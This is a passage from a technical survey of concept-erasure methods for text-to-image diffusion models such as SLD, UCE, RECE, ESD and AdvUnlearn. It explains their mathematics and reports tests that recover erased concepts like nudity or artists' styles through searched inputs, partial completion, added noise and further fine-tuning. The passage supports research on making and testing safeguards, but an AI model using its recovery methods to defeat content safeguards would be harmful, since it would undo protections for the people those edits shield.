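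Even perfect retraining guarantees none of the four claims. A retrained model is most likely to satisfy rarity in the unconditional distribution, because it has no examples to teach it that the concept is common. Rarity under the concept's own name usually follows, but only if the deletion was thorough. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which the character appears. When prompted with his name, the model generates a recognisable Mickey Mouse.

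### Combinations, close styles and copies

A model may also assemble a removed concept from parts that were not removed. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains the model. The remaining data still contain spiders, comic-book art, red and blue clothing and human figures, and the new model may combine them into something very close to Spiderman. Deleting these too would make this less likely, but it would also remove a lot of material the developer wanted to keep.

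Their other example, a phone number, shows that the chance of producing an output depends on the prompt. A model that writes ten digits at random will produce one particular number once in ten billion attempts. That violates the support-based definition but satisfies any practical bound. But if a user supplies the first nine digits, the model completes the number once in ten attempts without having learned anything about it.

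Facts about people can return in the same way. A retrained model that has learned from data about similar people may correctly infer someone's health condition from an address and some demographic details in the prompt. Requiring a removed concept to be rare under every prompt is therefore too strict for a model that can follow descriptions, unless the definition excludes prompts that supply most of the concept.

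Styles raise a different difficulty, because the formal definitions take the set of forbidden images as given and somebody has to decide where that set ends. A blue, swirling night sky by another painter may or may not count as Van Gogh. In practice, the editing method partly decides this. Many methods redirect the target concept to a replacement, and *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) varied the kind of replacement for ten concepts while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Replacements that overlapped with the target left more of it in place. Unrelated replacements suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts, mainly the target's close neighbours. The best compromise was a sibling, a concept from the same category that lacks the target's defining features. A model retrained without Van Gogh would still have its training images of neighbouring styles, so damage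 to those styles takes an edited model further from that ideal.

Finding a starting point from which an edited model produces a concept does not show that the model has kept that concept, because even an untrained model can be made to copy an image. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unrestricted search for a starting point can make a randomly initialised diffusion model, which has learned no concepts, reproduce a target image. In Stable Diffusion, the starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, enough for details of the picture to come from the noise instead of the weights.

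Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, use a more reasonable standard, counting a concept as forgotten if no probable starting point leads to a good image of it. None of the nine editing methods they examined met this standard on the concepts tested. They also shuffled small patches of a church photograph, and an edited model could still roughly reproduce the result. Random noise of the size used as a starting point has a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The starting point for the intact church had a value of 23,050, fairly close to random noise, but the one for the shuffled church had a value of 23,890, about seven standard deviations away, so normal sampling would almost never draw it.

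Still, a start that looks ordinary may be one of a vast number. The rate at which a concept appears is the combined probability of all the starts that lead to it, and finding some of them doesn't give that total. Given Rusanovsky and colleagues' result, the concept could still appear very rarely under random sampling.

A search for hidden knowledge is more informative when researchers also run it on a model that never learned the concept. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), searches for text inputs that produce a concept worked significantly worse when the training data had represented that concept poorly. This suggests that the success of these searches depends at least partly on what the model has learned.

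## Safety edits that act through the prompt in image models

An editor can weaken a prompt's influence in the guidance formula, in the text encoder, in the cross-attention matrices or in the rest of the noise-predicting network. Any of these edits may also shift the null prediction. Some methods hold it fixed, while others don't constrain it.

### Extra terms in the guidance formula

The simplest safeguards leave the weights alone. In negative prompting, someone writes a second prompt describing what should stay out of the picture, and the software uses its prediction, $e_n$, in place of the null prediction:

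$$e = e_n + s\,(e_c - e_n)$$

With the earlier values for a single number in the image, $e_u = 0.2$ and $e_c = 0.6$, and with $e_n = 0.7$, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives −0.05 instead of the usual 3.2. At a scale of 1, $e_n$ cancels and the negative prompt has no effect.

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, object that negative prompting gives operators little control over how much the image changes. It also uses up a tool that users want for their own purposes. Their method, SLD, keeps the null prediction and subtracts a safety term inside the bracket:

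$$e = e_u + s\,(e_c - e_u - \gamma), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(e_S - e_u)$$

Here $e_S$ is the prediction for a fixed text that lists unwanted content, such as hate, violence and nudity. Each number in the image has its own weight $\mu$, which is zero where $e_c$ exceeds $e_S$ by at least a small threshold. Elsewhere the weight grows with the gap between $e_c$ and $e_S$, up to 1. If $e_S = 0.7$, the gap is large enough to give a weight of 1, so $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.55.

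Two refinements limit the damage to the rest of the picture. The software can delay the safety term for a few steps so that the composition forms first, and it strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way. Schramowski and colleagues offer four settings. The weakest waits 15 steps, out of about 50 in a typical run, and the strongest starts at once. For nudity, they found that the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger ones a dress. On I2P, their collection of 4,703 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the strongest setting cut the share of such images from 39 to 9 percent, while negative prompting cut it to 18 percent. Some of the remaining 9 percent were images that the classifiers wrongly flagged.

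Under the null prompt, $e_c$ equals $e_u$ and ordinary guidance does nothing, but the safety term remains:

$$e = e_u - s\,\gamma$$

In the example, this gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.5 = −3.55. An operator who keeps SLD running therefore also steers unprompted images away from the listed content, and a negative prompt has a similar effect. But the weights still hold the original prior, and other software can sample from it. SLD depends on that prior, because the model can steer away only from content it has learned. For that reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data.

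Another method works in the same part of the system but behaves differently without a prompt. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single list with groups of examples, each paired with a harmless counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". At each step, the software compares the direction of $e_c - e_u$ with the corresponding direction for the unwanted concept. If the two are similar enough, it locates the affected regions of the image and pushes each one away from the unwanted content and towards the harmless counterpart. Under the null prompt, $e_c - e_u$ is zero and has no direction, so the comparison cannot trigger the safeguard unless the operator adds a special rule. Without that rule, the method would not correct nudity in an unprompted image, whereas SLD would.

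*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) overwrites intermediate values inside the network, again without changing its weights. The method first runs one prompt that contains the target concept and one that does not, and records the values in the network's feed-forward layers, which process each location of the image separately. During later image generation, it replaces the values most closely tied to the concept with values from the prompt without it. Feed-forward layers run under every prompt, so the overwriting also alters images generated without a prompt while it is switched on.

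### Closed-form edits of cross-attention

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, directly rewrite the matrices that produce the cross-attention keys and values. For each matrix, their method, UCE, looks for the $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_0\, c_i^* \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_0\, c_j \rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The vectors $c_i$ come from the concepts to be erased, and each has a replacement $c_i^*$. The vectors $c_j$ come from concepts to be preserved. The first sum is small if the new matrix treats "Van Gogh" as the old one treated, say, "art". The second is small if it treats the preserved concepts as before.

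This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line through points. The total is a quadratic function of the entries of $W$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum in one calculation:

$$W = W_0 \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} \Big) \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} \Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation needs no training images and takes less than a minute.

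A simpler case shows what happens to the empty string. Suppose the editor erases one vector $c$, preserves nothing in particular, and adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$ on the overall size of the change. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, include such a penalty in their version of the objective. The solution then shifts the output for any text vector $v$ by

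$$(W - W_0)\,v = \frac{c \cdot v}{\lVert c \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; W_0\,(c^* - c)$$

The shift always has the same direction, and its size depends on how much $v$ overlaps with $c$. If $c$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the output for $c$ moves 91 percent of the way to its replacement, and a vector whose overlap $c \cdot v$ is 0.3 shifts by 27 percent of the full distance. The vectors for the empty string keep their old keys and values if they have no overlap with $c$. Otherwise, the editor has to put the empty string on the preserved list.

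Gandikota and colleagues replace artistic styles with a general word such as "art", and nudity with the empty prompt. After the edit, the word "nudity" supplies roughly the same keys and values as an empty prompt. Gong and colleagues prompted a model edited this way with the single word "nudity", and it produced landscapes and other unrelated pictures, much as one would expect from sampling the prior.

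The side effects grow with the number of edits. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some, and listed the rest as concepts to preserve. FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 with 100 artists erased, and 72.40 with 500 erased. A matrix of fixed size cannot satisfy so many separate constraints exactly, and the errors spread to unrelated prompts.

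UCE also leaves gaps, because other text vectors can still make the edited matrices produce much of the output that the erased word used to. Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, repeatedly finds such vectors and erases them in the same way. The whole process takes about three seconds. Erasing these extra vectors at full length badly damaged unrelated images, so RECE adds a penalty that keeps them short. By the formula above, erasing a very short vector barely changes the output for anything else, including the empty string.

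*Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the UCE calculation in a way that yields a sparse matrix, where many entries are zero. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, whether or not it is a diffusion model.

Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, changed how an editor decides what belongs to a concept. They compute $e_c - e_u$ for every entry in the text encoder's vocabulary and look for words that steer the image in nearly the same way as the target. Their edit then removes these words' directions from the value vectors, except for any part shared with words to be kept. The projection applies to the values of every prompt, so it can also affect the empty string. But the search uses only differences from the null prediction, which cancel out anything the model already generates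 without a prompt, so it cannot show how common the target is in the prior.

### Choosing a replacement

Retraining can also map a concept to a replacement. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, summarise many earlier methods in one objective. If $e'$ stands for the edited model's predictions and $e$ for the original's, it is

$$\lVert e'(c) - e(r) \rVert^2 + \lVert e'(n) - e(n) \rVert^2$$

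The first term makes the concept's prompt $c$ behave like the replacement $r$. The second keeps the response to a neutral prompt $n$ unchanged. If $n$ is the empty string, the objective holds the null prediction fixed, so the edit is conditional by design.

To compare replacements, Bui and colleagues chose 25 concepts in five groups and generated 500 images for each. Mapping "English springer", a breed of dog, to the empty prompt removed the breed completely but also made the model much worse at drawing similar breeds. Vehicles and most other unrelated things hardly changed. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which got worse after edits to almost any concept. The original model had drawn these correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

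Replacing a concept with a synonym did the least damage but also removed the least of the concept. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best replacement was a close relative that is not a synonym, such as another spaniel for the English springer. This agrees with the result for sibling concepts in *SELECT*.

Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for such a replacement automatically. The method's second term preserves the response to the chosen replacement instead of to a neutral prompt. This is a reasonable way to protect similar concepts, but it removes the term that preserved the null prediction.

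### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train a model to move away from a concept without choosing a replacement. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name. The derivation starts from a distribution in which an image loses probability the better it fits the concept $c$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c \mid x)^{h}}$$

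The number $h$ is the erasure strength. In the two-caption example, the implied classifier gives 0.90 for images with Van Gogh brushwork and 0.02 for the others. With $h = 1$, dividing by these values cuts the Van Gogh share from 8.9 percent to about 0.24 percent.

Taking logarithms and gradients at each noise level gives

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(x_t) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) - h\, \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t)$$

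In terms of noise predictions, by the same conversion as for guidance, this becomes

$$e_{\text{new}} = e_u - h\,(e_c - e_u)$$

This is the guidance formula with a scale of $-h$.

The distribution $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ has no prompt in it. Taken literally, it is a new prior in which Van Gogh images are rare. In training, however, Gandikota and colleagues use $e_{\text{new}}$ as the target only for the concept's own prompt:

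$$\lVert e'_c - [\,e_u - h\,(e_c - e_u)\,] \rVert^2$$

A derivation that would suit a prior-level edit thus leads to a loss for a conditioning-level one.

At each training step, the edited model partly denoises random noise using the concept's prompt. A frozen copy of the original model computes $e_u$ and $e_c$ for the partly denoised image, and the update moves the edited model's prompted prediction closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues train for 1,000 steps.

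With $e_u = 0.2$, $e_c = 0.6$ and $h = 1$, the new conditional prediction is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the null prediction has not drifted, guidance gives the following results:

| Guidance scale | Original model | After ESD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 7.5 | 3.2 | −2.8 |

At a scale of 7.5, the software computes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.2 − 0.2), so guidance amplifies the push away from the concept as it amplified the pull towards it before the edit. The edit has no effect at a scale of 0.

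#### Which weights to train

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x, the variant confined to cross-attention, for artistic styles, where the edit should apply when a prompt names the artist. For nudity and objects, which can appear when the prompt doesn't mention them, they recommend ESD-u, which trains the network's other weights. To support this choice, they compare two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases.

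The "u" stands for "unconditional", and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) still calls these weights unconditional layers. The name means that the layers don't take text as a direct input, but it doesn't indicate whether the training changes the null prediction.

Layers outside cross-attention also receive features the text has already influenced, so they can learn to respond differently when the concept's prompt is present. Suppose a toy network predicts $a + bm$, where $m$ measures how strongly the prompt shows up in the features and is zero under the null prompt. At first $a = 0.2$ and $bm = 0.4$. ESD has to lower the prompted prediction by 0.8, from 0.6 to −0.2, and any changes to $a$ and $b$ that achieve this satisfy the loss. Gradient descent divides the reduction between $a$ and $bm$ in the ratio 1 to $m^2$. The null prediction, $a$, therefore falls to −0.2 if $m = 1$, to 0.12 if $m = 3$, and to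 0.192 if $m = 10$.

Although the edit changes every weight in the toy network, it remains more conditional the more clearly the features mark the prompt. A real network has hundreds of millions of weights, and the loss doesn't determine how the change is divided among them. Lu and colleagues found that ESD-u behaves like guidance-based avoidance, which suggests that much of its effect is conditional.

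ESD-u's effect extends well beyond prompts that name the erased concept. Gandikota and colleagues erased "nudity" and tested the model on the I2P prompts, many of which never mention it. The number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. All of these images were still conditioned on prompts, so the result shows that the edit carries over to other prompts, but not that it changed the prior. ESD-x also carries over to some extent. After edits that targeted paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris", the tower appeared in an average of 38 out of 100 images generated from the prompt "Eiffel Tower", down from 79.

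Stronger erasure does more damage to images of other objects. With $h = 1$, ESD-u removed 83 percent of nudity cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 percent. With $h = 10$, it removed 92 percent and lowered accuracy by 34 percent. Some objects were hard to remove. An edit meant to erase churches mostly removed their crosses, and a classifier still recognised 54 percent of the images as churches, down from 74 percent before the edit.

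Later tests recovered concepts that ESD had erased, contrary to Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users cannot circumvent it even if they have the weights. ESD has no separate filter for users to switch off, but its loss covers only the concept's prompt, so it doesn't guarantee that other prompts won't produce the concept.

### Retraining the text encoder

The ESD target can also be used to train the text encoder while the noise-predicting network stays unchanged. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with AdvUnlearn, a method that aims to make an edit withstand prompts designed to defeat it. Training alternates between finding an altered prompt that brings the concept back and updating the encoder so that this prompt also leads to the ESD target.

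This kind of training alone made ordinary images noticeably worse, so Zhang and colleagues added a second loss that keeps the model's predictions close to the original's for 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of" some object. They also compared editing the encoder with editing the noise-predicting network. The recovery rate (the share of trials in which a test brings the concept back) was 65 percent after training the network and 21 percent after training the encoder, which also gave slightly better image quality. Each of the 1,000 training steps took 79 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 22 hours in total.

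The retrained encoder also works in other models that use the same type of encoder. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of the model used in training, it lowered the recovery rate from 96 to 16 percent. In DreamShaper, a more distant relative, the rate fell only from 90 to 61 percent.

Neither part of the loss constrains the vectors the encoder produces for the empty string. The ESD target includes the original model's null prediction only as a fixed value, and the 243 harmless prompts all name an object. Training may therefore change the empty-string vectors, which would shift the null prediction. The noise-predicting network would still produce the same output from the old vectors. Any change in unprompted images therefore comes from the network's inputs, and the network retains everything it has learned about the concept.

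### Holding the null prediction fixed

*All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) keeps the model's null prediction fixed to protect its general quality. Classifier-free guidance combines an unconditional gradient with an implied classifier, and Hong, Lee and Woo argue that changing the classifier term for one prompt is enough to change that prompt's meaning. The unconditional gradient contributes to every guided image, so any drift in it acts like an extra, unrequested concept.

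With equal guidance scales for the old and new concepts, and leaving out constant factors, the loss in its basic form is

$$\lVert (e'_c - \mathrm{sg}[e'_u]) - (e_r - e_u) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert e'_u - e_u \rVert^2$$

The first term trains the model to produce the classifier term of a replacement $r$ when given the concept's prompt. The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes $e'_u$ a constant there during training, so training can reduce the first term only through the prompted prediction. The null prediction could still drift because both predictions share weights, and the second term penalises this drift.

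If the replacement's prediction in the running example is 0.3, the concept's new conditional prediction is also 0.3. With a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95. The null prediction stays at 0.2, so the model's prior keeps whatever share of the concept it had. This holds more exactly as training gets closer to its goal.

Hong and colleagues train the final linear layer of each attention block, both self-attention and cross-attention. The edit is conditional even though many of these weights are not directly connected to the text.

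Hong and colleagues' method preserved ordinary images much better than ESD. They generated pictures of 1,000 random objects with the original and edited models from the same starting noise, then compared them using a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. Their method scored 0.76 and ESD scored 0.23. But ESD suppressed nudity more strongly, lowering a nudity detector's score from 0.69 to 0.04, while Hong and colleagues' method lowered it only to 0.33.

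Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty on drift. Given a real photograph containing nudity with noise added, the resulting model could remove both the noise and the nudity, even under the null prompt. This suggests that, without the penalty, the edit had spread to the null prediction. Raising $\lambda$ preserved the layout of images better but weakened the erasure.

### The practical case for editing the prompt's influence

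The most obvious argument for such edits is that they take less computation than retraining. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 hours of processor time according to Gandikota and colleagues' ESD paper. On the I2P prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 134 for the older model after ESD-u edited it in 1,000 small training steps. UCE and RECE take seconds to a minute, so a company that receives a complaint about one artist's name can act on it the same day. Kim and Qi point out that closed-form edits also avoid most of the trial and error of choosing training settings.

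Conditioning-level edits can also leave ordinary images nearly intact. Strong guidance magnifies any drift in the null prediction, the model's output for an empty prompt, so keeping it fixed protects every prompt unrelated to the concept. An edit that makes nudity rare in the whole distribution could also affect medical illustrations or paintings that a developer wants to keep.

These edits are also easy to reverse, so if one damages something important, the developer doesn't have to repeat the original training. An operator can switch SLD off, or choose a weaker setting for a professional artist than for a child. A developer who used UCE can restore the saved key and value matrices, and one who used AdvUnlearn can reinstall the original text encoder.

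These advantages matter most for a hosted service, because users of a released model can run it without SLD or train edited weights further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) observes that researchers have rarely examined whether concept erasure survives such training.

Developers can also combine these edits with changes to the training data. Schramowski and colleagues applied SLD to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, and the combination suppressed inappropriate content better than either method did alone.

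## Tests for what remains in an edited image model

A prompt that names an erased concept tests only the response the edit was meant to change. To find out what else an edited model can produce, researchers vary the text vectors, the sampler's starting image, the noise added during sampling, or the weights. Lu and colleagues ran several of these tests on the same edited models, so their results can be compared directly.

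### Two accounts of erasure

A model edited to erase dogs might return a landscape for "image of a dog" because it can no longer draw dogs, or because it still can but has lost the link from the word to the animal. A coherent picture doesn't rule out the first explanation, since diffusion models also return coherent pictures for strings of random letters.

Lu and colleagues distinguish two models of erasure that match these possibilities, guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. After avoidance, images of dogs remain probable, but the word "dog" no longer steers sampling towards them. After destruction, the prompt still steers sampling towards dogs, but the sampler ends at some nearby kind of image that is still probable.

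If the edit taught the model to avoid dogs, other inputs should bring them back, the old prompt should give varied pictures, and images of similar animals should be mostly unaffected. If the edit destroyed what the model had learned about dogs, they should be hard to recover by any route, the old prompt should keep giving the same substitute, and images of neighbouring concepts should get worse. The models that Cho and colleagues trained without Van Gogh consistently produced one substitute style, which fits the destruction account.

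The distinction between avoidance and destruction doesn't exactly match the one between conditioning-level and prior-level edits. Lu and colleagues classify a method by its behaviour across many tests, but an edit counts as prior-level only if it lowers the concept's share of unconditional samples, which must be measured separately.

For the experiments, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects, including churches, golf balls and French horns, and three artistic styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They used seven methods. UCE, RECE, ESD-x and ESD-u all aim at the response to a prompt. Gradient ascent trains the model on pictures of the concept with the sign of the loss reversed, so that it gets worse at predicting their noise. The task-vector method first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, and then moves the original weights $\theta$ the opposite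 way:

$$\theta_{\text{edited}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta)$$

Lu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.75, so the edit goes further in the opposite direction than training did. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

### What the tests recovered

The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column covers concepts that the edit should not have affected, so high numbers are good there.

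| Method | Plain prompts | Searched word vectors | Searched prompts | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
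| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful with plain prompts. They differ in tests with searched inputs, where a computer adjusts a word vector or the wording of a prompt to try to make the edited model produce the concept. With a searched word vector, the object appeared in 71.2 percent of images from the UCE models, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model, so the vector undid most of the edit. For models edited with gradient ascent, the figure was only 0.6 percent.

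In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and the edited model finishes the image. In the noise test, the sampler adds extra randomness at each step to explore a wider range of images. Models edited with UCE and with both variants of ESD also produced the erased concepts under these tests.

The result for ESD-u is the most informative because it tests whether an edit outside cross-attention damages the model's knowledge of the concept itself. Searched word vectors recovered the concept from ESD-u at a rate of 31.8 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for ESD-x, but ESD-u's rates on most tests are still far above those of gradient ascent and the task vector. This is consistent with ESD-u's loss, which covers only the concept's own prompt. Lu and colleagues trained both ESD variants for 200 steps, a fifth of the number in the original ESD paper, so longer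 training might have lowered these rates.

Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how far the generated pictures moved from the original concept as erasure became stronger. With gradient ascent and the task vector, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit, and the pictures often converged on one substitute. With the ESD variants, further strengthening made less and less difference, and the pictures were varied and resembled those generated without a prompt. These results match the two accounts, though Lu and colleagues note that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too.

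CLIP also measures how well a picture matches a text, and these scores support the same conclusion. Among the seven methods, gradient ascent's pictures under plain prompts matched the erased concept's name best (24.3, compared with 19.6 for STEREO), yet the classifier almost never recognised the object in them. This would be expected if the prompt still steered towards the concept and the sampler stopped just short of it.

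### Mixed cases

Some methods pass one test and fail another. STEREO limited recovery to 6.3 percent under searched word vectors, but the object appeared in 21.2 percent of images when the model took over a partly generated picture after 10 steps. STEREO's training includes a search for inputs that revive the concept, so it should do best on tests that use searched inputs. RECE withstood searched prompts fairly well (7.2 percent) but not searched word vectors (58.2 percent). The task-vector model resisted both searches but could still recognisably fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

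Averages also hide individual successes. In an example from Lu and colleagues, both input searches failed to recover a church from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO, but adding noise to the sampling recovered it. They therefore recommend using several kinds of test.

For the noise figures, the researchers made 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the concept. If each image had an independent 1 percent chance of showing the object, and the selection always found it, the object would turn up in about 21 percent of trials. Much of ESD-u's rise from 1.0 to 27.7 percent could therefore be due to this selection. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a noise-based test with one image per trial, run on a different set of edited models, recovered the concept in only 4 percent of trials on average.

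### Thorough removal and damage to other concepts

The methods that resisted the tests best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised 52.2 percent of unrelated objects, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. STEREO and the task vector also scored well below the four prompt-directed methods. When Lu and colleagues erased Van Gogh, for example, gradient ascent and STEREO interfered most with churches and with Picasso's style.

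Gradient ascent almost eliminated the target but cut recognition of unrelated objects by about a third. Severe general damage therefore doesn't explain these results, although it would let a model pass any recovery test, because the model would draw nothing well. The edit still wasn't selective enough. Making a concept improbable requires changing the network's predictions for pictures of that concept, and other concepts with similar shapes and textures depend on many of the same weights.

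Results from seven methods on one model suggest a pattern but don't establish a general rule, and they don't rule out better compromises. For example, ESD-u preserved unrelated objects about as well as ESD-x did, with about half the recovery rate for searched word vectors.

### How much steering a concept needs

The tests so far ask whether some input leads to the concept. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how hard one has to push. The method adds a small correction to the noise prediction at each step and looks for the least total correction that makes the edited model produce the concept. In theory, this minimum has an exact meaning:

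$$B = -\log P(\text{concept})$$

Here $P(\text{concept})$ is the probability that the model produces the concept without any push. A common concept needs almost no correction, and a very rare one needs a lot.

Zhu compared the estimates with counts from 1,500 ordinary images per model, using different detectors for the two measurements. The table below shows the results for nudity when prompts explicitly request it. The last column applies the formula to the measured share.

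| Method | Estimated push | Share of images with nudity | Push implied by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | near 0 | 85.5% | 0.2 |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% | 1.8 |
| ESD-x | 75.5 | 9.8% | 2.3 |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 4.3 |

The order is right, but the sizes are far off. If the true value were 224.5, the concept would practically never appear, yet it appeared in about one in seventy images with RECE. Zhu therefore relies only on the ranking, which was correct in all 18 comparisons between two methods that erased the same concept. Eleven of those comparisons were easy to rank because they involved SLD, which suppressed very little under these prompts.

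SLD's result also shows that the outcome of a plain-prompt test depends heavily on the prompts. The share was 14.1 percent on I2P's sexual-content prompts, instead of 85.5 percent.

Zhu concludes that fine-tuning with ESD removes a concept from the model's noise predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues find that ESD-x only makes the model avoid it. These results are compatible despite the apparent conflict, because Zhu uses the concept's own prompt, with guidance on, when measuring the correction needed to bring the concept back. ESD makes the guided prediction for that prompt point away from the concept, so the correction has to overcome the guidance. A large correction is therefore evidence only about the conditional distribution for that prompt, not about the prior or other prompts. Zhu reports that some edited models needed a large correction, yet a search over text prompts still recovered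 the concept.

Zhu also used the measurement to guide a further closed-form edit, which removed the directions along which a concept had returned. In the UCE model, nudity fell from 16.2 percent of images to none in 1,500, and pictures for unrelated prompts still matched their text. In the RECE model with churches erased, the share of images showing a church fell from 7.1 to 2.1 percent, but pictures of other things changed more. Zhu's counts come from prompts that name the concept, so they don't show whether a word vector found by search would still recover it.

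### Tests that supply part of the answer

In Lu and colleagues' inpainting test, the edited model filled in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the erased concept. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of the completed pictures, whatever the method. But it classified the whole picture, and about four fifths of that was original, so these figures are weak evidence of what the model drew. CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more useful. They fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 22.7 for STEREO and only to 26.9 for UCE.

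The completion test has a milder form of the same problem. The original model has set some of the composition after 10 steps, so an edited model might finish a roughly church-shaped picture as a church even if it retains little information about churches. The supplied picture isn't enough, though, since the task-vector models completed the object only 6.1 percent of the time. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) uses a similar test, which gives the edited model half-finished images of the concept partway through sampling. It interprets success as a sign that the weights retain the concept, although some of the success may come from the supplied images.

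Rusanovsky and colleagues supply even more, because their search for a starting point begins with the finished target picture. They found at least ten clearly different starting points for each picture they examined this way, so an edit that blocked one would leave the others. However, their check with a scrambled church photograph suggests that some of this success reflects the power of the search.

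Shi and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the test's. They recorded how the original model's internal values change when a prompt names one concept instead of a similar one, such as a cat instead of a dog. They then added a small, fixed part of that change to the edited model's internal values and compared the results with those from adding random changes of the same size. Of the 78 combinations of six editing methods and 13 concepts, 67 were suitable for testing.

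At least one of two versions of the test recovered the concept, as judged by the detector, in 40 of the 67 combinations. These included 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles or copyrighted characters and logos. ESD-u again fell short of removal, with five concepts recovered. A concept could also remain when the test failed to recover it. The main test did not restore Van Gogh's style in any model, but a cruder direction, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, brought the brushwork back.

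Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory because they adjusted parts of the design after seeing test results. In a new trial with everything fixed beforehand, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 images from a UCE model and in none of 48 with random changes. Detectors can also give false positives, since some "recovered" images contained cat fur but no cat. Human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random changes.

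The added direction came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The results therefore show that an edited network can still turn the internal signal for a cat into a picture of one. It is still unknown how much information about cats the edit left in the weights.

### Revival by further training

People who download a model often train it further on their own pictures, which can unintentionally bring back an erased concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then trained the edited models on other material of the same general kind. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and continued training with pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased people and objects.

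| Method | Celebrities before | Celebrities after | Objects before | Objects after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
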